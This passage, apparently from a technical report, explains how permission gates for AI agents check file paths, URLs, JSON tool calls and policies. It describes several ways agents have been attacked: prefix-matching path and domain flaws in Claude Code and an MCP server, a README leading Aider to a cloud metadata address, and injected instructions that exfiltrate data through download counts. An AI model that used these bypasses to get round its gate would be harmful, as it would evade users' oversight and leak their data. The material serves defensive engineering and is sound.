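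Caruca produced correct specifications for 59 of 60 commands. On a larger set of 120 commands, its descriptions of options and arguments were 99.7% correct. It produced partial specifications for 103 of them within an hour, and only one took more than a day. By comparison, two experts had spent over 200 hours just studying the documentation of 120 commands to decide which types of argument the system needed.

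Lamprou and colleagues built Caruca for tools that speed up scripts or find bugs in them. Its limits matter more in a security gate. By default, it tries at most four options at a time, which covers 99.998% of the commands in a large collection of scripts from GitHub, but an attacker can choose a command that ordinary scripts never contain. Caruca also ignores environment variables. A gate could still use its results if it approved only combinations that Caruca had tested, escalated the rest and restricted environment variables separately, as ShellPlan does.

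Maintaining specifications is mostly worthwhile for a small set of common programs. Adding one for `nl`, which ShellPlan lacked, should take little effort. Writing one for every program on a developer's machine would take far more work, and the checker can instead send commands that use rare programs to a person for review.

Specifications can't describe what common build and test tools do, because tools such as `make` and the Python test runner `pytest` run code from the project. A specification can limit `npm` to `npm test`, but that command also runs project code. The agent may have edited that code, so permission to edit files and run tests amounts to permission to run almost any code.

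In Li's recordings of agents fixing bugs, ShellPlan approved 398 steps under a policy that allowed `pytest`. Leaving aside the stated exceptions, 44 of them had effects that the policy prohibited, and all 44 were `pytest` runs. None of the 348 steps that used only specified programs had such effects. Many of the test runs may have been harmless, since tests often create files, but the gate could not determine that from their arguments. Asking a person to approve every test run would make a coding agent tedious to use, so a developer who wants the agent to test its own work needs to run the tests in a sandbox.

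## Putting file paths and URLs into one form

A utility specification can show that `sort -o todo.txt` writes to `todo.txt`, but not which file on the disk that is. `todo.txt`, `./todo.txt` and `src/../todo.txt` normally refer to the same file, and a web page can also have several URLs. A policy checker has to convert these names to one form before it can apply rules that let an agent write only inside its project or fetch pages only from certain sites.

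### Finding the file behind a path

Suppose an agent may write only inside `/home/ana/app`. A gate can check a path in four steps:

1. **Make the path absolute.** A relative path such as `todo.txt` starts from the current directory, so the gate puts that directory in front of it. This must be the directory of the process that will open the file. An earlier `cd` may have moved the shell away from where the agent started.
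2. **Resolve dot segments and symbolic links.** The segment `.` means the current folder and `..` means its parent. A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that points to another path. The gate works through the path from left to right and follows each link when it reaches it.
3. **Compare the path with the permitted folder, component by component.** The components are the names between the slashes. The gate must put the permitted folder through the first two steps as well, because the user may have named it through a link.
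4. **Compare names as the file system does.** File systems differ over whether two names that vary in letter case or Unicode encoding refer to the same file.

The order within the second step matters. If `manual` is a link to `/srv/docs/v2`, the operating system resolves `manual/../index.txt` to `/srv/docs/index.txt`. A gate that first deleted `manual/..` from the text would get `index.txt` in the current directory. Bash's `cd` command normally deletes `manual/..` in this way, while a program such as `cat` passes the path to the operating system, which follows the link.

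If the permitted folder has components $f_1, \ldots, f_k$ and the path has components $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, then the path is inside the folder when:

$$n \ge k \quad\text{and}\quad p_i \equiv f_i \;\text{ for every } i \le k$$

Here $\equiv$ means that the file system treats the two names as the same. A simpler test, which only asks whether the path's text begins with the folder's text, gives wrong answers:

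| Path | Begins with `/home/ana/app` | Inside the folder |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/app/todo.txt` | Yes | Yes |
| `/home/ana/app-notes/todo.txt` | Yes | No |
| `/home/ana/music/todo.txt` | No | No |

The folder `app-notes` is a sibling of `app`, and its name begins with the same three letters. The component test rejects it because the third component of its path is `app-notes`, not `app`.

Letter case is harder because no single rule works everywhere. Macs and Windows computers normally treat `Notes.txt` and `notes.txt` as one file, while Linux normally treats them as two. A gate that ignores case may therefore extend a permission to a different file on Linux, and one that distinguishes case may fail to apply a deny rule on a Mac. Unicode causes a similar problem because "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The gate can avoid reimplementing these rules by getting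 the identity number of each folder above the file from the operating system and comparing it with that of the permitted folder. If the file doesn't exist yet, the gate can start from the folder that will contain it.

Some aliases can't be detected from the path alone. A hard link gives a file a second name, and neither name points to the other. Another process may also change a symbolic link after the gate has resolved it, so the program that opens the file needs protection too.

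### Path faults in Claude Code and an MCP server

Claude Code once used the prefix test. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) describes how this flaw let an attacker reach files outside the agent's working directory. The attacker needed a prompt injection and either an existing folder whose name began with the working directory's name or a way to create one. The entry rates its severity 9.1 out of 10, which seems high given those conditions. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.2.111.

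Anthropic's filesystem server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, had the same flaw. The server gives a model access to files in folders the user has chosen. According to OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), it could also give access to files whose path merely shared a prefix with one of those folders (CVE-2025-53110). OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025) covers CVE-2025-53109, in which symbolic links inside a permitted folder led to files elsewhere.

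Version 2025.7.1 fixed both server faults. Comparing components would have prevented the prefix fault but not the link fault, since a link can lead out of the folder even when the path has all the right components. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported all three faults, so they may reflect where one researcher looked more than how common the mistake is.

### Two standards for splitting a URL

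The components of a URL have different roles. In `https://docs.example.com:443/guide?lang=en`, the scheme is `https`, the host is `docs.example.com`, the port is `443`, the path is `/guide` and the query is `lang=en`. A URL can also contain user information, such as a user name, before the host, with `@` separating the two. A quick reader may mistake the user name for the host, especially if the user name looks like a familiar site.

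*URI Generic Syntax* (Berners-Lee et al., 2005), the internet standard known as RFC 3986, defines these components with a grammar. It also defines percent codes, which represent characters as numbers, such as `%2F` for a slash. A program must split the URL before it decodes these codes, because a decoded slash could look like a separator. It should apply its security checks after decoding, and it must never decode the same text twice, a mistake that also let attacks past web firewalls.

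The RFC's rules for normalizing URLs turn `HTTPS://Docs.Example.COM:443/guide/../install%2Dnotes` into `https://docs.example.com/install-notes`. They lowercase the scheme and host, drop the default port, remove the dot segment `..` along with the `guide` before it, and decode `%2D` to a hyphen. The path keeps its letter case because servers may distinguish `/Install` from `/install`.

Browsers follow a different document, WHATWG's *URL Standard*, which gives an algorithm for processing any text, even if it isn't a valid URL. W3C (2011) published an early version of such rules, describing them as a "willful violation" of RFC 3986. The RFC doesn't define how to handle errors, but browsers had to cope with the malformed links already on the web.

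The two standards disagree in several ways that matter to a gate:

| Input | RFC 3986 | WHATWG, for web URLs |
|---|---|---|
| A backslash where a slash belongs | Invalid | Treats it as a slash |
| `https:example.org`, without slashes | A path and no host | The host `example.org` |
| A tab or line break inside the URL | Invalid | Removes it |
| An IPv4 address in an unusual number format | Not an IPv4 address | Converts it to an ordinary address |
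| `%2D` in a path | Becomes a hyphen in normal form | Stays as it is |

WHATWG intends its standard to replace the RFC. But Blok (2022) objected that the standards body behind the RFC had not endorsed the replacement, and that each document covers things the other leaves out. Even if a gate's developers choose the better standard, the library that makes the request may follow the other one, or neither.

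### How often URL parsers disagree

The security companies Claroty and Snyk published a joint study of this problem in January 2022. The researchers tested unusual URLs on a browser, download tools and parsers in several programming languages, and compared how each one split the URLs into components. They then searched web applications and open-source libraries for code where differences in parsing could do harm.

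The companies count the results differently. Claroty's *Exploiting URL Parsing Confusion* lists 16 libraries and tools and five kinds of inconsistency, while Snyk's *URL confusion vulnerabilities in the wild* (2022) lists 15 libraries and tools and four kinds. Both include missing or malformed schemes, an irregular number of slashes, the use of backslashes, and unexpected percent-encoding. Claroty adds a fifth kind, in which a program parses a URL without the special rules for its scheme. Both list the same eight vulnerabilities, in software written in Python, Ruby, PHP, JavaScript and C.

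Claroty's clearest example comes from Log4j, a Java logging library with a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. Its developers tried to limit the damage by allowing connections only to listed hosts. The code checked the host with one parser and made the connection with another. On some systems the parsers extracted different hosts from the same URL, so the check approved a local address while the program contacted a remote one.

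*Equivocal URLs* (Reynolds, Bates and Bailey, 2022) found thousands of differences among widely used URL parsers and grouped them into seven pitfalls. Every parser tested departed from the standards somewhere. The most serious differences could make two programs send requests for the same URL to different hosts, and the researchers used such ambiguity to evade the URL classifiers of Google Safe Browsing and VirusTotal. The study's URLs were chosen to cause trouble, so the results don't show how often parsers disagree about ordinary links, but they do show that an attacker who can choose the URL has many differences to exploit.

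More recent tests have found faults in individual parsers. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a program by Kallus and Smith that generated URLs from a grammar and exposed several previously unknown bugs in Python parsers. *Ephyra* (2026), which tests whether software keeps to stated properties, reports 12 bugs in the ada-url project. In one, a function given an overlong host and port changed the host, dropped the port and reported success. *Parsing Millions of URLs per Second* (2023), which introduced ada-url, describes an effort to support the WHATWG standard completely, but even a parser developed with that aim can differ from the standard. At least five of the 12 bugs now have fixes, so two versions of the same library can also differ from each other.

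### Checking a web request

Anne van Kesteren, who edits the WHATWG standard, gives simple advice on URL filters. Van Kesteren (2026) would never filter unparsed text and would make sure the whole system used the same parser. Snyk similarly recommends parsing a URL once, where it enters the system, and passing on the parsed request. For an agent's fetch tool, this leads to the following procedure:

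1. **Parse the URL with the library that will make the request.** If the gate and the fetcher are separate programs, the gate can send the fetcher the parsed components instead of the original text.
2. **Check the scheme, user information and port.** Most fetch tools need only `https` and perhaps `http`. The gate can refuse user information altogether, along with any port the policy doesn't list. An unexpected port may belong to another service, such as email, which could interpret part of the request as a command.
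3. **Normalize the host.** The gate converts it to lowercase, puts international names into their ASCII form and decides how to treat a final dot. It converts IP addresses to numbers before comparing them, because the same address can have several spellings.
4. **Match whole labels.** Labels are the parts of a host name between the dots.
5. **Look up the host's IP addresses and check each one.** The fetcher then connects to an address that passed, without a second lookup that could return a different one.
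6. **Repeat the procedure after every redirect.** The fetcher must not follow redirects on its own. It returns each new URL to the gate, which starts again from the first step and stops after a fixed number.

The gate should also refuse when a component is missing. If it only checks whether the host is on a denylist, it will pass a URL in which it finds no host, even though the fetcher may find one.

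Restricting the scheme matters because a `file:` URL can turn a web request into a read from the local disk. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) includes a task based on LocalAI, an application for running models. GPT-5.6 Sol had to restore missing code, including a function that fetched a URL and accepted `file:` addresses. The model's version worked but would read any path on the disk. The reference solution resolved the path and confined it to the models folder, which none of the tested models did. If a tool must support `file:` URLs, those URLs need the path check too.

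### Matching host names by label

Unlike a file path, a host name puts its most general part last, so a rule that covers a domain and its subdomains must compare labels from the right. A rule for `example.com` and its subdomains should match `docs.example.com`, whose last two labels are `example` and `com`, but not `myexample.com`, which only ends in the same letters, or a longer name that starts with `example.com`. If a rule is for a single host, the gate should require all the labels to match.

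Claude Code got this wrong in its WebFetch tool, which fetches pages for the model. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) describes CVE-2026-24052, in which the agent used `startsWith()` to recognize trusted domains such as `docs.python.org`. An attacker could pass this check by registering a different domain whose name began with a trusted one. The agent might then send requests there without the user's consent, possibly with private data. Anthropic fixed the fault in version 1.0.111. This fault and the one in Claude Code's path checks, described in an advisory six months earlier, both came from treating a structured name as a string of characters.

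The normalizer has to handle the remaining details the same way as the fetcher. WHATWG treats `example.com` and `example.com.` as different hosts, but both usually lead to the same server, so a deny rule should cover both. For international names, the ASCII form keeps a lookalike letter from matching the letter it resembles, and it is also safer to show to the person approving the request.

### Checking the address and every redirect

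Even a correctly matched domain name may lead somewhere the user didn't intend, because the domain's owner can point it to an IP address inside the network where the agent runs. Using a server or agent to reach such addresses is called *server-side request forgery*. *ToFu* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' tools, describes URL checks that reject loopback addresses (the computer itself), private networks, link-local addresses (the immediate network) and cloud metadata services. A metadata service gives a cloud computer information about itself, which can include passwords or keys.

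*AgentLens* (2026) found this fault in Aider, an open-source coding agent. Aider asked the user to confirm a URL but did not check whether it led to an internal address. In the test, a project's README gave a metadata address as the location of documentation, and Aider requested it after confirmation. A user could easily approve that request, because the numeric address doesn't look dangerous to someone who doesn't recognize it.

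Web developers often miss this too. In *SSRF vs. Developers*, Wessels, Koch and colleagues (2024) examined 237 places where PHP applications passed outside input to a function that makes requests. The vast majority were vulnerable, and only two applications had safe versions of the feature. Coding agents learn partly from such programs, so their developers shouldn't assume that an agent will add the checks when it writes a fetch tool.

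A redirect can bypass all the earlier checks, because the permitted server replies with a new URL that most libraries can follow automatically. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) includes two versions of a URL fetcher, one that checks every redirect against an allowlist and one that checks only the original URL. Both pass the project's tests, because the tests include redirects but none to a host outside the list. To catch this mistake, a developer has to write a test in which a permitted site redirects to a forbidden one.

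### When another program makes the request

A gate can't always share a parser with the program that makes the request. When an agent runs the download tool `curl` in a shell, `curl` parses the URL itself after the gate has approved the command. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, warned against this arrangement in *Don't mix URL parsers* (2022). Van Kesteren, who edits one of the two URL standards and so is not a neutral judge, says `curl` implements neither. He calls its tolerance of bad input "a huge security issue", but says attackers have apparently made little use of it.

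The gate can reduce the risk by accepting only plain URLs in commands. It might require `https://`, a host made of lowercase ASCII letters, digits, hyphens and dots, and no user information or backslashes. The host's last label should contain a letter and not look like a number in any format. Parsers are much less likely to disagree about such URLs. The gate should escalate commands that use `curl`'s option for following redirects, because it can't check the later addresses.

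The alternative is to send all the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that makes requests on its behalf. The proxy can check the address and each redirect, whichever program the agent uses, but it adds another parser that may have faults. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that runs agents in small virtual machines and controls their traffic this way. The system's developers fed generated input to 15 of its parts and found nine faults, six of them in the proxy. In the most serious, a Go library found no host in a certain form of request, and the check let the request through. The proxy then sent on a request that named another site and contained a real secret. That site could have received the secret, depending on how the receiving system routed the request. The developers have fixed all nine faults.

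### What a host rule leaves open

A host rule controls where a request goes, but many organizations and strangers may share one host. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes a case that perfect parsing would not have prevented. Claude Code allowed requests to all of `huggingface.co`, a site where people publish AI models, without asking the user, including requests to pages an attacker controlled. The site counted certain requests as downloads, so an attacker who had injected instructions could make the agent encode private data in its pattern of requests and then recover the data from the counts. Anthropic fixed the fault in version 2.1.163 of Claude Code.

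The agent in this case only needed to download files, so a rule that permits reading from a site but forbids uploading to it can still let data out. Adding the path to the rule helps if one part of the site belongs to a trusted publisher, but the gate must then interpret paths the same way the server does. For example, RFC 3986 treats an encoded slash and a literal one as different, but a server may decode the encoded slash and treat them alike. The gate can avoid that problem by escalating paths with encoded separators. Keeping secrets away from an agent that can fetch pages anyone may edit is safer still.

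Fetching a URL also brings data in. A permitted code-hosting site may use the same host name to serve both the official documentation and a README that contains a prompt injection. Approving the fetch should therefore not make the gate more lenient about the agent's next command.

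## Checking API and tool calls that arrive as structured data

Many agent tools don't take a shell command. A calendar, storage or payment service usually offers a list of named operations, and the model requests one by sending arguments in JSON, a text format that stores values under names:

```json
{
  "tool": "create_event",
  "arguments": {
    "calendar": "team",
    "title": "Budget | first draft",
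    "start": "2027-01-12T10:00:00Z",
    "attendees": ["ben@example.com"]
  }
}
```

This call is easier to check than a shell line because the values are already separate, and JSON has no variables, wildcards or embedded commands to expand, so the `|` in the title is an ordinary character. The list of tools is also finite, whereas an agent with a shell can start any program on the machine. But the gate and the calendar service can still interpret the same call differently.

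### How a gate and a service can disagree

A call might give two values under the name `calendar`. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the standard known as RFC 8259, advises against duplicate names but doesn't forbid them, and warns that programs handle them unpredictably. Many keep only the last value, some report an error and others return every value. *Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects* (Hatlen, 2017) reported that the database MySQL kept the first value. *Lix JSON parser silently accepts duplicate object keys* (sky1e, 2026) reported that the package manager Lix kept the last. If a gate kept the first value and a service kept the last, the gate could approve an event on one calendar and the service could create it on another.

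Numbers can change too. Many programs store them in a 64-bit floating-point format, and Bray notes that such programs agree exactly only on whole numbers between $-(2^{53}-1)$ and $2^{53}-1$. Just outside that range, `9007199254740993` becomes `9007199254740992`, which could identify a different event, so it is safer to represent long identifiers as strings.

The same JSON string can be written in several ways. For example, `"a\\b"` and `"a\u005Cb"` are the same string, so the gate has to compare parsed values rather than the original text. It should also refuse strings that contain invalid Unicode, because programs may disagree about the length of such strings or crash on them. A developer may have to turn on strict parsing, since the standard lets parsers accept extensions to JSON.

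The gate and the service may also interpret a call differently even when they parse its JSON identically. A field that the gate ignores may switch on a feature of the service. A missing field may take a default value that the gate never checked. If the calendar makes events public unless the call includes a `visibility` field, a rule against public events won't match the call above.

Several operations may also have the same effect. If the service can create events through `create_event`, `copy_event` and `import_calendar`, a rule that covers only `create_event` misses the other two. Shell denylists have the same weakness, but here a developer can at least read the whole list of tools.

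Two parts of the same gate can also interpret a request differently. Jing's gate accepts both shell commands and structured requests, and the code that prepared them once gave the same field different roles. As a result, the gate gave opposite verdicts on the same request, depending on whether it arrived as a shell command or as structured data.

### From a tool call to a checked request

A gate can avoid most of these problems with the following procedure:

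1. Parse the JSON once with a strict parser. Refuse duplicate names, invalid Unicode and anything that isn't standard JSON.
2. Validate the result against the tool's schema, a machine-readable description of its fields and their types. Refuse unknown fields, which JSON Schema, the usual language for these descriptions, allows by default.
3. Fill in every default value explicitly.
4. Identify the caller, the action and the resource. The caller's identity should come from the login session, because the model could put anyone's name in an argument. All operations that create events should map to the same action.
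5. Evaluate the rules on the completed object.
6. Build a new request from that object and send it to the service in place of the original text.

After the fourth step, the calendar call looks like this:

```json
{
  "caller": "ana",
  "action": "event.create",
  "resource": "calendar/team",
  "context": {
    "title": "Budget | first draft",
    "start": "2027-01-12T10:00:00Z",
    "attendees": ["ben@example.com"],
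    "duration_minutes": 30,
    "visibility": "public"
  }
}
```

If the policy forbids public events, the gate refuses this call, and the model can try again with `"visibility": "private"`. If the gate had applied that rule before filling in the defaults, the call would have passed. A rule that *requires* `visibility` to be private would have refused the call either way, so requiring a value is safer than forbidding one when a field may be missing.

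AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gives a similar example for its AgentCore service. A refund call becomes a request that takes its caller from the user's login token and its action from the tool's name. The resource is the gateway that all the agent's calls pass through, not the customer's order, so a rule about a particular order has to check the call's arguments.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a gate whose policy decision includes both a verdict and the "shaped request" that goes to the service. The gate in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) runs the original call unchanged. This is fine if the gate and the tool share one parsed object, but not if the tool parses the text again. That gate also allows the call if it crashes, to avoid blocking legitimate work, but a security gate should fail closed.

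### What canonical JSON is good for

Two JSON texts can contain the same data but differ in spacing, the order of property names, or number format. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785), by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines one exact text for each set of data. A program removes the spaces between tokens, sorts the property names at every level, and writes numbers and strings in a fixed way, so `4.50` becomes `4.5`. Lists keep their order because it may carry meaning.

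The main purpose of canonical text is hashing and signing. If $C(x)$ is the canonical text of a call $x$ and $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, the gate can store $H(C(x))$ when a person approves the call. It can later compare hashes to check whether a call matches the approved one, even if a program has reordered the fields in between.

Canonical JSON is less useful for deciding whether a call is acceptable. It leaves 10:00 UTC and 11:00 in Paris in January as different strings, although they are the same time. It doesn't fill in default values or unify different Unicode encodings of "é". It also can't reveal a duplicate name if a lenient parser has already discarded one of the values. Rundgren and colleagues require programs to parse and validate signed data before acting on it, so canonicalization should come after validation and can't replace it.

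### Code inside a field

A tool called `run_query` might have a single field, `sql`. Validation guarantees only that the field contains a string, so the gate also needs a parser for the language inside it. For SQL, the language of most databases, the parser has to match the dialect of the database that runs the query. Checking that the query begins with `SELECT`, the keyword for reading, isn't enough, because some databases let such a query call functions that change data. A shell command in a `command` field needs all the parsing and checks that the earlier sections describe, and a web address needs the URL checks.

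The developer can often avoid the problem with a narrower tool. A `find_orders` tool could take a customer and a date, and its code could pass them as parameters to a fixed query, so the database would never interpret them as SQL. A read-only database account adds a second safeguard.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language for agent safety rules. Each rule responds to an event, tests some conditions, and then stops the agent, asks the user or takes another step. For a household robot, the events are separate actions such as `pick` and `open`. For a coding agent, every script arrives as the same `PythonREPL` event, so a condition has to determine whether the code contains, for example, a destructive command. In tests, the rules prevented all the hazardous robot actions but only a little over 90% of the unsafe code. This is consistent with structured actions being easier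 to check than code, but the two sets of tasks are too different to attribute the whole gap to the form of the requests.

### What policy systems match on

Cedar is a policy language from Amazon whose rules refer to a caller, an action, a resource and a context. In AgentCore, AWS applies these rules at a gateway that intercepts every tool call. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the service generates a Cedar schema from the agent's list of tools. Each tool becomes an action, and each argument gets a type. AgentCore checks every policy against this schema, which should catch a rule that refers to a misspelled argument. The context contains only the current call's arguments, so a rule can limit the size of a single refund but not the total refunded in a day.

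A schema can't catch a condition that is valid but wrong. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the example requirement lets a user named John process refunds of $500 or less, but the policy meant to enforce it permits only amounts below 500. This mistake blocks a refund of exactly $500 that should be allowed, while the opposite mistake would allow a refund that should be blocked.

Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source engine, is more general. Its rules can test any JSON document, so developers must decide how to represent the caller, action and resource.

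Progent matches on tool names and typed arguments, and its policy changes with the task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of a rule that allows a Slack message only if the recipient is `alice`. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only when:

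$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

An SMT solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, checks this condition. Any change that would allow a new call needs approval, so instructions hidden in an email can't silently give the agent more permissions.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents for banking, Slack, travel and office work. With GPT-4o, now an old model, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The simulated user approved every expansion of the policy in this test, so the solver's check can't explain the improvement. Most of the reduction came from the first policy, which alone lowered the rate to 2.5%. Progent can't stop attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, such as tricking a shopping agent into choosing the attacker's product.

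### Compiling a written policy into rules

A company may already have a written policy for its staff or its agents. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns such a document into rules for a gate, in four passes:

1. It splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools that the rule should cover. It does this five times.
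3. Ordinary code compares each proposed rule with the tools' schemas, and repairs or rejects faulty ones. A majority vote then removes rules that appeared in too few of the five attempts.
4. The compiler writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

Each rule blocks a call either while a condition holds or until it holds. The finished gate makes each decision in microseconds without a model. It relies on the call's arguments, the results of earlier tools and the user's own messages, but never on the agent's claims. If an injected instruction makes the agent claim that the user has approved a payment, the claim has no effect.

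The checks in the third pass are necessary because a gate will enforce a faulty rule exactly as written. The model turned a sentence about authenticating customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. Another rule required the user's confirmation just to look up a flight. Yu and colleagues found structural faults in 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. When they turned the checks off for a separate set of proposals, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

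A mismatched argument name can also silently disable a prohibition. In one case, the compiler attached a condition on the field `recipient` to an email tool whose field is `recipients`. The condition had no value to test, so the rule never blocked a call. Without a check for this mistake, 2.1% to 14.3% of attacks in three AgentDojo suites succeeded through a call that ran. With the check, 0% to 0.7% did, although the rule sets for two of the suites also differed in other ways.

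These checks can't establish that a rule matches the meaning of its clause. To look for mismatches, NOMOS replays the rules on recordings of an agent running without a gate. In one case, this exposed a rule that forbade payment requests for overdue bills, the only bills for which the policy allowed them. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 requests in successful runs.

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service with its own written policies. The share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. These rates assume that every change needs its own confirmation. If one confirmation can cover several changes, the share fell from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the retailer. With the gate, the airline agent made a third as many changes but completed 47.6%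 of its tasks, up from 39.2%. That difference could be chance, but the gain in tasks that the agent completed repeatedly, in two to four attempts, was statistically significant. The retail agent's success rate hardly changed.

On AgentDojo, the cost depended heavily on the type of work:

| Suite | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Harmless tasks completed, without and with the gate |
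|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

The Slack agent became almost useless because its tasks often involve acting on something it has read, such as summarizing an article that a colleague posted. The gate allows only targets that the user named, so it blocks the colleague's link as well as an attacker's. A more precise parser wouldn't help, because the two calls have the same structure.

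The zero for banking also leaves out some harm. In 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent sent an injected payment to someone already in the account's history, which the policy permits. The gate doesn't inspect free text, so it stopped an attempt to smuggle data out in the description of a $0 transfer only because the recipient was unknown.

Yu and colleagues also ran Progent on the banking tasks with the same small model, and 5.6% of attacks succeeded. Many of these involved requests that didn't name an account, such as paying a bill "like last month", so a policy based on the request couldn't specify the allowed recipient. The comparison favors NOMOS somewhat, because its developers wrote the AgentDojo policies and knew the attacks. The τ²-bench policies came with the benchmark, so those results are better evidence. The NOMOS code is not public.

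### Replacing the shell with typed actions

A developer could also remove the shell and give the agent only typed actions, which are operations with named arguments of fixed types. The running example might become two calls, one that searches `src` and returns sorted results and one that writes them to `todo.txt`. The gate wouldn't have to parse shell syntax, and the agent couldn't start an unlisted program.

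Jing's gate bases its decisions on an operation, its operands and the resolved locations of any files. It decided all 61 cases in a fixed table correctly, in two rounds. Jing then changed the gate's logic in 50 ways, one at a time, and the tests detected 46 of the changes. In another experiment, 25 of 65 scripts had prohibited effects when they ran without the gate, and none did with it. All eight harmless scripts still ran. AppArmor, a security system built into Linux, did not prevent 8 of the 25 effects when Jing gave it the same policy.

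This is weaker evidence for removing the shell than it seems, because in these experiments another component first had to parse the shell text and convert it into typed actions. At one stage, a command that failed to parse reached the gate with an empty list of arguments, so the gate had no target to refuse. Jing changed the converter to report the failure, which the gate treats as a reason to refuse. The gate can also accept structured requests directly, but the table comparing the two routes has only seven cases.

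Jing also tested the gate on 216 commands from an earlier Windows study. It allowed 30 that, according to the study's records, it should have stopped. Jing attributes 20 of these to how the cases were adapted for Linux and the other 10 to real differences between the platforms. Jing wrote the test cases, the rules and the deliberate faults, so all three may reflect the same oversights.

Typed actions also protect only against effects their types describe. Jing's gate models files, so a network request has no target for it to check. At first, the gate sent every action without a file target to a person. When Jing relaxed this rule for commands that only print text, the gate allowed a recursive deletion because a stray space had prevented the converter from finding the target. Jing then kept the stricter rule for any command whose arguments look like paths.

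An agent's job determines what it loses without a shell. A customer service agent needs a few dozen operations that a developer can list in advance, so typed actions suit it well. A coding agent often has to combine programs in ways nobody planned. Developers would have to write and maintain a tool for each new need, and a typed `run_tests` action would still be no safer than `npm test`.

For coding agents, a mixture of typed tools and limited shell access seems best. Typed tools can handle searching, reading and editing files, while the gate escalates any shell command outside a small, well-understood subset. Capable models can probably adapt to these limits, as most did when ShellPlan refused their first command. Developers can add typed tools for the commands that people most often have to approve.

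## Matching the policy and settling unclear commands

By this stage the gate has recorded the programs a command would start, the files and hosts it would access, and anything the gate couldn't interpret. The policy has separate rules for these parts, but the application needs one decision on the whole command.

### Combining the verdicts

For the running example, `grep -rn "TODO" src | sort > todo.txt`, a policy might give these results:

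| Part | Matching rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `grep -rn TODO src` | Allow searches inside the project | allow |
| `sort` | Allow `sort` within its specification | allow |
| Overwrite `todo.txt` | None | ask |

The gate applies the strictest verdict, so it asks for confirmation before running any part of the command. If the target were a file the policy protects, a single *deny* would block the whole command despite both approvals.

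Let $M(p)$ be the set of verdicts from all the rules that match part $p$, with the verdicts ordered from *allow* through *ask* to *deny*. Let $w$ be the strictest warning from the parser and the other structural checks, or *allow* if there is none. Then:

$$v(p) = \begin{cases} \max M(p) & \text{if any rule matches} \\ \text{ask} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad v(c) = \max\big(w,\, v(p_1), \ldots, v(p_n)\big)$$

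The default of *ask* applies only when no rule matches. If the gate included it in every comparison, allow rules would never take effect. With this method, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and adding a check can only make the verdict stricter. The policy loosens only when someone removes a restriction or writes an allow rule for something no rule covered before.

When a command has several plausible interpretations, an allow rule should match only if it fits all of them, while a deny rule should match if it fits any. In Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, an allow rule applies to a symbolic link only if it matches both the path the model requested and the file the link leads to, while a deny rule applies if it matches either. Similarly, a rule that denies `rm` still matches if the command sets any variable first, but an allow rule matches only if the variable is on a list of safe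 ones.

These protections fail if a later component can replace the verdict with a looser one, which is how the precedence errors in Li's study arose. In Claude Code, no settings file can remove a deny rule set in another, but mods, a kind of extension that users can install, are a documented exception. On a computer with neither an organization's managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, so installing one means trusting it with the whole policy.

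Rules in OpenAI's Codex default to `allow`, so an author who forgets to state a decision in a rule approves the command and lets it run outside the sandbox. It would be safer for the program to reject a rule without a decision when it loads the file.

### Asking a person

A gate that returns *ask* leaves the decision to the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about a feature that replaces most prompts with a model's judgment, reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. It doesn't give a sample size, a period or a breakdown by type of command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%, also without those details.

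A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only 3% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Finding out whether people read the prompts requires knowing how many dangerous commands they catch.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts. It had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic judge blocked 89% of the same commands.

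This is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 93% figure, though it probably overstates the problem somewhat. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also published the study to support its choice of a new default. Still, the drop over a session is hard to explain unless repeated prompts make people less careful.

The result changes how much credit a gate deserves for escalating a command. If the gate denies a share $D$ of dangerous commands and escalates a share $A$, and the reviewer catches a share $r$ of those, the share it stops is:

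$$D + rA$$

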